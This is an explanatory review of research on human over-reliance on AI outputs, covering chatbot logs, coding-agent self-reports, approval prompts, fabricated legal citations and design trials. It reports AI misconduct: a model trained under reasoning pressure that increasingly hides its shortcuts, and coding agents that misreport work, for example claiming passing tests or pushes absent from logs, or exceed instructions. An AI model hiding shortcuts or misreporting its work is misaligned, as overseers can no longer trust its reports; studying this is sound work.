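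Training can make reasoning text look better while making it less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a run in which the training process could see the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

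Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning text would have concluded that it was improving. Suppose shortcuts rose by the same 26%. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which were unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which were unmentioned. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the figures do not describe what Gemini users would see.

When a model's reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one depends partly on how often it leaves its shortcuts unmentioned. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its answers and never mentions one that it did not take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, an answer whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. Reading the text is still worthwhile in the second case, since it lowers the reader's estimate from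 10% to 3.9%. But the reader cannot tell from the text which of the two models wrote it, and the model that omits more of its shortcuts will appear to take fewer.

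## Records of how people use deployed systems

Records of real use are a better guide to how people normally treat AI outputs than laboratory studies, where participants usually know that researchers are studying how they judge an AI's work. But nobody has marked the answers in these records as right or wrong, and in most logs researchers can see only what the user did next.

### Replies to chatbot answers

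Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations run up to October 2025. Some come from people who shared them publicly, and others from ChatGPT users who agreed to the collection. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these replies into three categories:

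- Accepting means carrying on without any visible question or objection. The user need not say that they agree.
- Checking means asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.

In Biswas and Lin's example, which resembles the deadline case, a chatbot answers that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, and one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging.

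In their replies, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. The other 71.3% count as accepted, but this is not an over-reliance rate because the data do not show which answers were right. Answers also count as accepted if the user silently opened a link or searched the web before carrying on. The last answer in each conversation is left out because it has no reply, although it may be the one the user acted on.

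Users who visibly checked an answer did not necessarily verify it. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but it sends the question back to the system that gave the answer. The model's labelling of replies was also imperfect. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Many answers mentioned evidence without providing it. Phrases that invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because only about two-thirds of the detected phrases in a small sample actually invoked an authority, and some links that users saw may be missing from the released data. Still, a phrase such as "according to the official notice" can make an error seem less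 likely without making the answer easier to check.

Users checked answers only slightly more often when the wording expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, length, model and other differences, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for answers with such wording. For example, if users checked 20 answers without it for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 with it. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher.

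Hedges had a clearer effect in the experiments, but there they appeared in the opening words. In ordinary chats, a hedge may come deep in a long answer, and hedges may be too common to attract attention. Biswas and Lin detected uncertainty in 62% of answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Some users may also have responded to the hedge by looking elsewhere, which the chat records would not show.

Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This is consistent with the finding in *The Decision to Verify* that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. But the topic also mattered, since conversations about technical help were much more likely than those about writing to be in the top tenth.

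### Agents' summaries of their own work

A chatbot user sees the whole answer, but a developer who leaves a coding agent to work alone often returns to a short self-report and may read nothing else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such self-reports with the agents' action logs in 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A tool call is one action, such as reading a file or running a command.

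Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that the self-report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim in the report refers to) / (all actions in the log).

In an invented example, an agent fixes a bug in a booking form. Its log has ten actions: five file reads, two edits and three commands, one of which runs the tests. Its self-report reads, "I fixed the date check, and all tests pass." The first claim refers to one edit and the second to the test command, so the report leaves out eight of the ten actions, and omission is 0.8.

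The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the types of action from the self-report alone. The "reader" was a language model. In the example, it might list one edit and one command. Both are right, so precision is 1, but they cover only two of the ten actions, so recall is 0.2. The score combines the two:

recoverability = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.33.

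In the real sessions, average omission was 0.906, so self-reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. The share of actions recovered could be lower, since a list with no mistakes would score 0.2 if it covered only one action in nine.

A short summary can still be good. The median session had 59 actions and the median self-report made four claims, so even a perfect report of that length could refer to only 7% of the actions. Developers rarely need to hear about every file the agent opened. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate was a weak warning sign.

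These measures are also a poor guide to whether a summary is true. Suppose the three commands in the booking example only searched the test files, and the agent never ran the tests. "All tests pass" would have no support in the log. Omission would rise to 0.9, but recoverability would stay at 0.33 because the reader would still correctly guess that the agent had run a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a real self-report with this problem. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

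The researchers could not establish how common such claims were because one of their validation steps failed. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model classified most of the rest. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's classifications by hand, they found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had marked 67% as supported. Their labels matched the model's on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance.

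Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. They kept the omission figure because a lenient judge counts too many actions as included in the report, which would understate omission.

They also tested whether self-reports describe the original plan instead of the work done. Agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. For each session, the researchers calculated how much of the report's sequence of actions appeared in the plan and subtracted how much of it appeared in the log. A positive result means the report was closer to the plan than to the log. The median was zero, but the result tended to rise as the work departed from the plan (correlation of 0.55).

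Part of this rise comes from how the measure works. It can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log. Developers still have reason to be careful with summaries of work that changed course, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears.

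### Developers who object

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to publish them. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe a later version, with almost 18,000 sessions, in *SWE-chat* (2026). In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

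Developers therefore object far more often than the chatbot users did, perhaps because a program that doesn't run is an obvious error. But frequent objections don't show that developers catch most errors. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they shared the writing with the agent. As Baumann and colleagues point out, the agent's code may have been better, or developers may have examined it less closely.

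A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 when the developer and the agent shared the work. This favours the second explanation, although the projects may also have differed. Developers objected about as often in both kinds of session, so the difference would not have shown up in the rate of objections.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers object to. They combined an earlier version of SWE-chat with another collection, totaling 20,574 sessions. Using a language model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer's message showed that the agent had gone against their instructions or intentions. An episode could involve more than one problem.

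| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% |

When agents misreported their work, they typically claimed success too early. An agent might say that an upload had worked, and the developer's next message would show that it had not. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall, but the share that involved misreporting grew.

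Developers noticed all of these errors. A developer who believed a false report had no reason to object, so the study misses the errors that matter most for over-reliance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses errors that developers fixed without mentioning them.

The same restriction affects another result. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed 91.5% after the developer objected and only 3.0% on its own initiative. The data exclude mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so the 3.0% figure does not show that agents rarely correct themselves. Most of the errors that developers noticed did little harm. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and in 11 episodes the agent did damage that was hard to reverse.

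### Approvals and interruptions

Some agents ask for permission before they act, which produces a record of each decision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

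Approving 97% of requests could be sensible, since most are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, an over-reliance rate of 86.4%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

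This fits theories of complacency, but the testers were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaced most requests for approval with an automated check.

People who approve fewer of an agent's actions do not necessarily oversee it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without individual approvals about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who let the agent run have to interrupt when it goes wrong, which people who approve every step rarely need to do.

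Anthropic sees users' interruptions of the agent as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but only 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

People can describe their checking accurately without revealing how well they do it. In interviews that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. Their accounts fit the approval records fairly well. Asking people only whether they review an agent's actions could be more misleading. Every tester who received the dangerous command had to decide whether to approve it, so all of them, including the 910 who let it through, could have truthfully answered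 yes.

### Fabricated court citations

Court records have an advantage over most logs, because a judge has often established that the AI's output was wrong. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

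In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the invented decisions than for citing them in the first place. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on those decisions.

A citation normally provides traceability because it tells the reader where a claim came from. ChatGPT's citations looked real, but they were generated text and pointed to nothing. Looking them up would have exposed the error. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Castel attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example, and the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly included its text and added links to its citations.

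Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

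The number of AI hallucination cases depends on what counts as a case. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 cases in the United States, while Lexis had marked 889 and Westlaw 797. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it cannot show which groups make more errors.

It is also unclear whether the problem is still growing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported that the number was rising each year. Robert's more recent figures for Charlotin's database show a fall during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. Recent decisions can take time to reach the database, so some of the fall may disappear as they are added.

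Meanwhile, more lawyers seem to be using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases of fabricated citations are falling, such citations may be becoming rarer per filing. But the survey figures don't measure how often people check AI outputs. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since anyone can look up whether a case exists but has to read it to find out whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

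Court cases prove that people sometimes accept fabricated citations and that this does harm. They do not show how often it happens, because a fabrication enters the count only if someone notices it and a court writes about it. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings prepared with AI × share with a fabricated citation × share that a court reports.

The number of reported cases alone can't establish how often filings prepared with AI contain fabricated citations, because it also depends on the share that courts report. For example, a million such filings would produce 2,500 reported cases if 0.5% contained a fabricated citation and courts reported half of those, or if 5% did and courts reported a twentieth.

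This uncertainty allows very different readings of the same database. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", while UNC Law Library finds it chilling that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught. Neither can calculate an over-reliance rate, because that would also require the number of fabricated citations that people rejected. Court records don't include citations that a lawyer looked up, failed to find and deleted before filing.

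## Trials of designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Researchers who plant errors can count the ones people catch, which court records leave out, and so test whether a new design helps people catch more. They also have to check whether people still accept correct answers, because a useless design that made people reject everything would also cut over-reliance to zero.

### Making people think before they take advice

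Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think about it before they can adopt the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

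In one version, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In a second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the comparison designs and 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the comparison designs and 27% with forcing, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

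Forcing did not improve results overall. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without. This 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded figures and may not be real. If it is, the formula used earlier for hedges implies that forcing people to think about every answer would help only if the AI were right less than 79% of the time (19 / (19 + 5)).

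Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. The table applies their results to 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time. It uses the same hypothetical warning system, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Where people have to wait | Good decisions gained when the AI is wrong | Good decisions lost when the AI is right | Total waiting time |
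|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 9.5 | 47.5 | 500 minutes |
| Flagged answers only (40 wrong, 95 right) | 7.6 | 4.8 | 68 minutes |

Selective forcing keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the cost, but it needs a warning system that works.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. The drop was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Their average rating fell from 3.75 to 3.44.

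The paper warns that because these people gained the most from forcing, it may widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, their success at the full task rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be due to chance. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient (from 8% to 29% for these people and from 9% to 26% for others).

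A gentler kind of cognitive forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

### Links to sources and visible contradictions

People who don't know a subject gain little from thinking first, but they can check a link. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations in mid-2024.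 All the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate.

| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent, right answer | Minutes spent, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Links | 26.6% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 20.1% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

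Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links on their own reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which few designs do. They added about 11 seconds on a right answer and 30 seconds on a wrong one, where the extra time could help people catch the error.

Links alone were best when Theta was wrong, and links with an explanation were best when it was right. By these figures, adding the explanation to the links gives more correct final answers if the AI is right more than 57% of the time. Most systems people would want to use are right more often than that, but adding the explanation also leads users to accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

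The over-reliance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Many participants would have made the same mistakes without Theta.

People opened a link in 26% of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the question wrong 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had links but didn't open one. Participants chose whether to click, so reading the source may not have caused this difference.

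Kim and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or broken links could increase over-reliance by making an answer look trustworthy. They did not test this, but their results give some reason to worry. The pages linked from Theta's wrong answers were mostly accurate, so they presumably did not support those answers. Adding the links still raised participants' average rating of how well the wrong answers were justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. It also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

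Contradictions within an answer had the opposite effect. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, some of this difference may come from the questions.

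The researchers propose software that highlights contradictions. This seems worth trying, since seven in ten people accepted answers that the text itself refuted. The software would not help with an error that is consistent throughout. It might also lead people to reject right answers because of a highlighted slip, but the experiment can't show how often, since none of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction.

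### Accuracy figures and traffic lights for doctors

Another approach is to have other AI models do some of the checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second randomised trial by Qazi's group, in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Physicians in the control group saw the recommendations alone.

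The others saw two additions, which the researchers call nudges. The first, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to give physicians realistic expectations from the start. The second was an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green at 100%.

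Physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudges might offset about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and separate groups of physicians.

The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. They don't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice or made better use of good advice, or how much extra time the nudges took. The physicians saw both nudges together, so the accuracy figure at the top may have contributed nothing. That figure was the same for every case, so physicians couldn't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt.

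The planted errors may also have made the lights look more effective than they would be in practice. Three other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a sensible recommendation. They may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could do real harm.

### Questions that make an answer feel checked

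Some assistants ask about the user's preferences before they answer. This can produce a more suitable answer, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that these questions also make people less careful. In their experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each task had firm requirements, and two of the three answers broke one of them. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

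| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Without the questions, people accepted correct answers more often than flawed ones by 22 percentage points, and with the questions the gap was 24 points. The questions made people more willing to accept an answer, but hardly better at telling a good one from a bad one. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's preferences better. The share of answers that people asked to change as a matter of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

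The harm was concentrated in the topics the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally, then recommended a suitable lock with a two-week delivery time. People accepted 60% of the answers with an error in a topic they had discussed and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. The second figure is close to the 39% for people who were asked no questions. People may have felt that the discussed topic was settled, or an answer that matched their stated preference may have looked right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

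Participants' general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that tested this feature with surveys would see higher satisfaction and stable trust, and would probably release it.

### A neutral tone and a search button

Making a chatbot less effusive takes no extra time for users. *The Decision to Verify* found that a warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, compared with a neutral one. It also multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.9, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper emphasizes the effect on wrong answers, but the two estimates are so close that warmth may simply make people agree more. If so, a neutral tone would reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more right answers.

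Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked or on their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The questions had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have picked a different wrong one.

Each answer in the experiment also had a web search button below it. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never visited one. A button like this mostly helps people who would have checked anyway.

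The paper recommends consulting a second AI because people who did so were more accurate. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who habitually ask several AIs may just be better at finding answers, so telling others to copy them might achieve little.

### Detecting over-reliance from behaviour

If some people hardly ever check AI outputs, a system could try to recognise them and intervene only when they need it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen with help from a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information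 and defend it.

In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied typically pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times within a minute. People who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. They were also more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot.

In one pattern, nine people first paused for a long time and asked a sceptical question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still tended to adopt the chatbot's ranking. The chatbot could always produce a justification, so asking for one did not protect them.

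The link between pasting and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance was scored. For the article and trip tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many planted errors survived in the participant's finished work. Pasting more text will therefore carry over more errors, while a very short summary will contain few even if the participant read carelessly. Time pressure could also explain the pasting, since participants had 15 minutes per task.

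The researchers suggest that a system could highlight names and numbers as users paste them, or show them a short restatement of the task that they can check or edit before their first request. They did not test these ideas, and they say they had too little data to build a predictive model. An employer who installed a detector based on this evidence would be monitoring staff closely for an uncertain benefit.

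### Training and approval prompts

Trials have produced little evidence on whether training reduces over-reliance on language models, though it appeals to employers because it doesn't require changing the product. Qazi's second trial admitted only physicians with at least 10 hours of instruction, so it shows that nudges can help people who already have training. Neither that trial nor the group's earlier one included an untrained group for comparison.

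*The Decision to Verify* offers weak evidence that knowledge of AI helps. People who said they knew more about AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. General distrust was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but lower accuracy when it was right. People who reported more knowledge did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. However, they rated their own knowledge, and a course might not give other people the same advantage.

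The content of training probably matters. In Skitka's flight simulator, a lesson about over-reliance led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, while adding "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

Approval prompts resemble that "Verify" label because they appear every time and seldom show what is unusual about the action. They also seem to become less effective with repetition. Testers in Anthropic's test of coding agents rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session, perhaps because they were tired or had learned that requests were nearly always safe. Either way, adding prompts for harmless actions may make people less likely to reject dangerous ones.

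A prompt might work better if users had to read the request to answer it. For example, before deleting files, an agent could ask the user to pick the affected folder from a list. This design borrows from cognitive forcing and would need its own trial.

### The deadline answer, redesigned

In the invented case of the university assistant, the applicant saw only the deadline "Friday, 5 p.m.", which the assistant had taken from last year's notice. The real deadline was noon on Wednesday. The table shows a display that could have given the applicant a reason to check.

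| Part of the display | What the applicant sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I'm not sure, but applications may close on Friday 13 March at 5 p.m." | Trial support: first-person doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and of some right ones |
| Claim most likely to be wrong | The date and time in red, with "Check this before you rely on it" | Trial support, if the system marks the right claim |
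| Source and its date | A link to "Admissions notice, 10 February 2025 (last year)" | Trial support for links; showing the date is an inference |
| Assumption | "This assumes that the deadline rule has not changed. I found no notice for this year." | Mostly inference, with weak support from small studies |
| Next step | The admissions office's telephone number | Inference: an easier check is more likely to happen |
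| Full log | A link to the searches, documents and versions | Inference: mainly useful to staff |

A simple rule, rather than the assistant, should determine when the warning appears, because the assistant might be as confident about last year's date as about this year's. If someone asks about a deadline and the newest notice found is from an earlier year, the display shows the warning and takes the publication date directly from the log.

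This rule would also flag old notices that are still correct, leading to unnecessary telephone calls. It would not flag a current notice that the assistant had misread, and the applicant might trust that answer more because other answers carry a warning.

Cognitive forcing has no obvious place in this design, because an applicant who doesn't know the deadline has nothing to think about during a 30-second wait. Clarifying questions also need some care. If the assistant first asked whether the course was undergraduate or postgraduate, the applicant might assume that it had found the right date for that course. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions, as the assumption line does, but they have not tested this suggestion.

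Nobody has tested the parts together either. An applicant in a hurry may read only the first line, so the doubt should appear there rather than beside the link to the log.

### A test for a design team

A design team can find out whether the new display works by planting errors and counting how many get through.

1. Collect real questions and establish the right answers. Write a right and a wrong version of each, and show each version to half of the participants, so that hard questions don't distort the comparison.
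2. Plant the kinds of error that the system really makes, such as outdated sources, missed conditions and omissions. Try them out first. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 people identified an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one identified a factual error that its source contradicted. If nobody can find an error, it cannot show which display is better.
3. Let the real system generate the warnings. If the designers place them by hand, the display will be better at finding errors in the test than it will be in use.
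4. Assign participants at random to the old or new display, and give a third group the questions without AI. That group shows how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.
5. Record whether participants accept each answer, what they finally decide and how long they take. Use a test environment, and tell participants about the errors afterwards, so that no real applicant misses a deadline.

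Suppose 200 people use the two displays, 100 on each, and every person sees 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. These results are invented:

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Under-reliance | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 128 of 1,600 (8%) |
| Average time per answer | 30 seconds | 36 seconds |

The new display catches more errors, but it also makes people reject more right answers and takes longer. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the team needs the share of answers that are right in ordinary use (p), the cost of accepting a wrong answer (L), the cost of rejecting a right one (R) and the extra time per answer (T). The average benefit per answer is

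(1 − p) × (fall in over-reliance) × L − p × (rise in under-reliance) × R − T.

If 95% of answers are right and rejecting a right answer leads to a 5-minute telephone call, the benefit in minutes is 0.05 × 0.20 × L − 0.95 × 0.03 × 5 − 0.1, where L is the number of minutes lost by accepting a wrong answer. The benefit is positive when L is more than about 24. Missing an application deadline is far worse than losing 24 minutes, so the university should adopt the new display. For an assistant that answers questions about library opening hours, the old display might be better.

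Adding participants reduces the margin of error more than adding questions per participant. If every response were independent, the 20-point fall in over-reliance would have a margin of error of about 7 points. But one person's responses tend to be alike, because some people check everything and others check nothing. In the extreme case where each person accepts either all four wrong answers or none, the margin doubles to about 14 points.

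Satisfaction can help predict whether people will use a display, but it should not be used to judge which display is safer. People were more satisfied when an assistant had asked them questions, but they also accepted more of its errors. In the meal experiment, when the advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

A single session also cannot show whether people will learn to ignore a red date. The team should repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use, with fewer planted errors, to see whether over-reliance has risen again.
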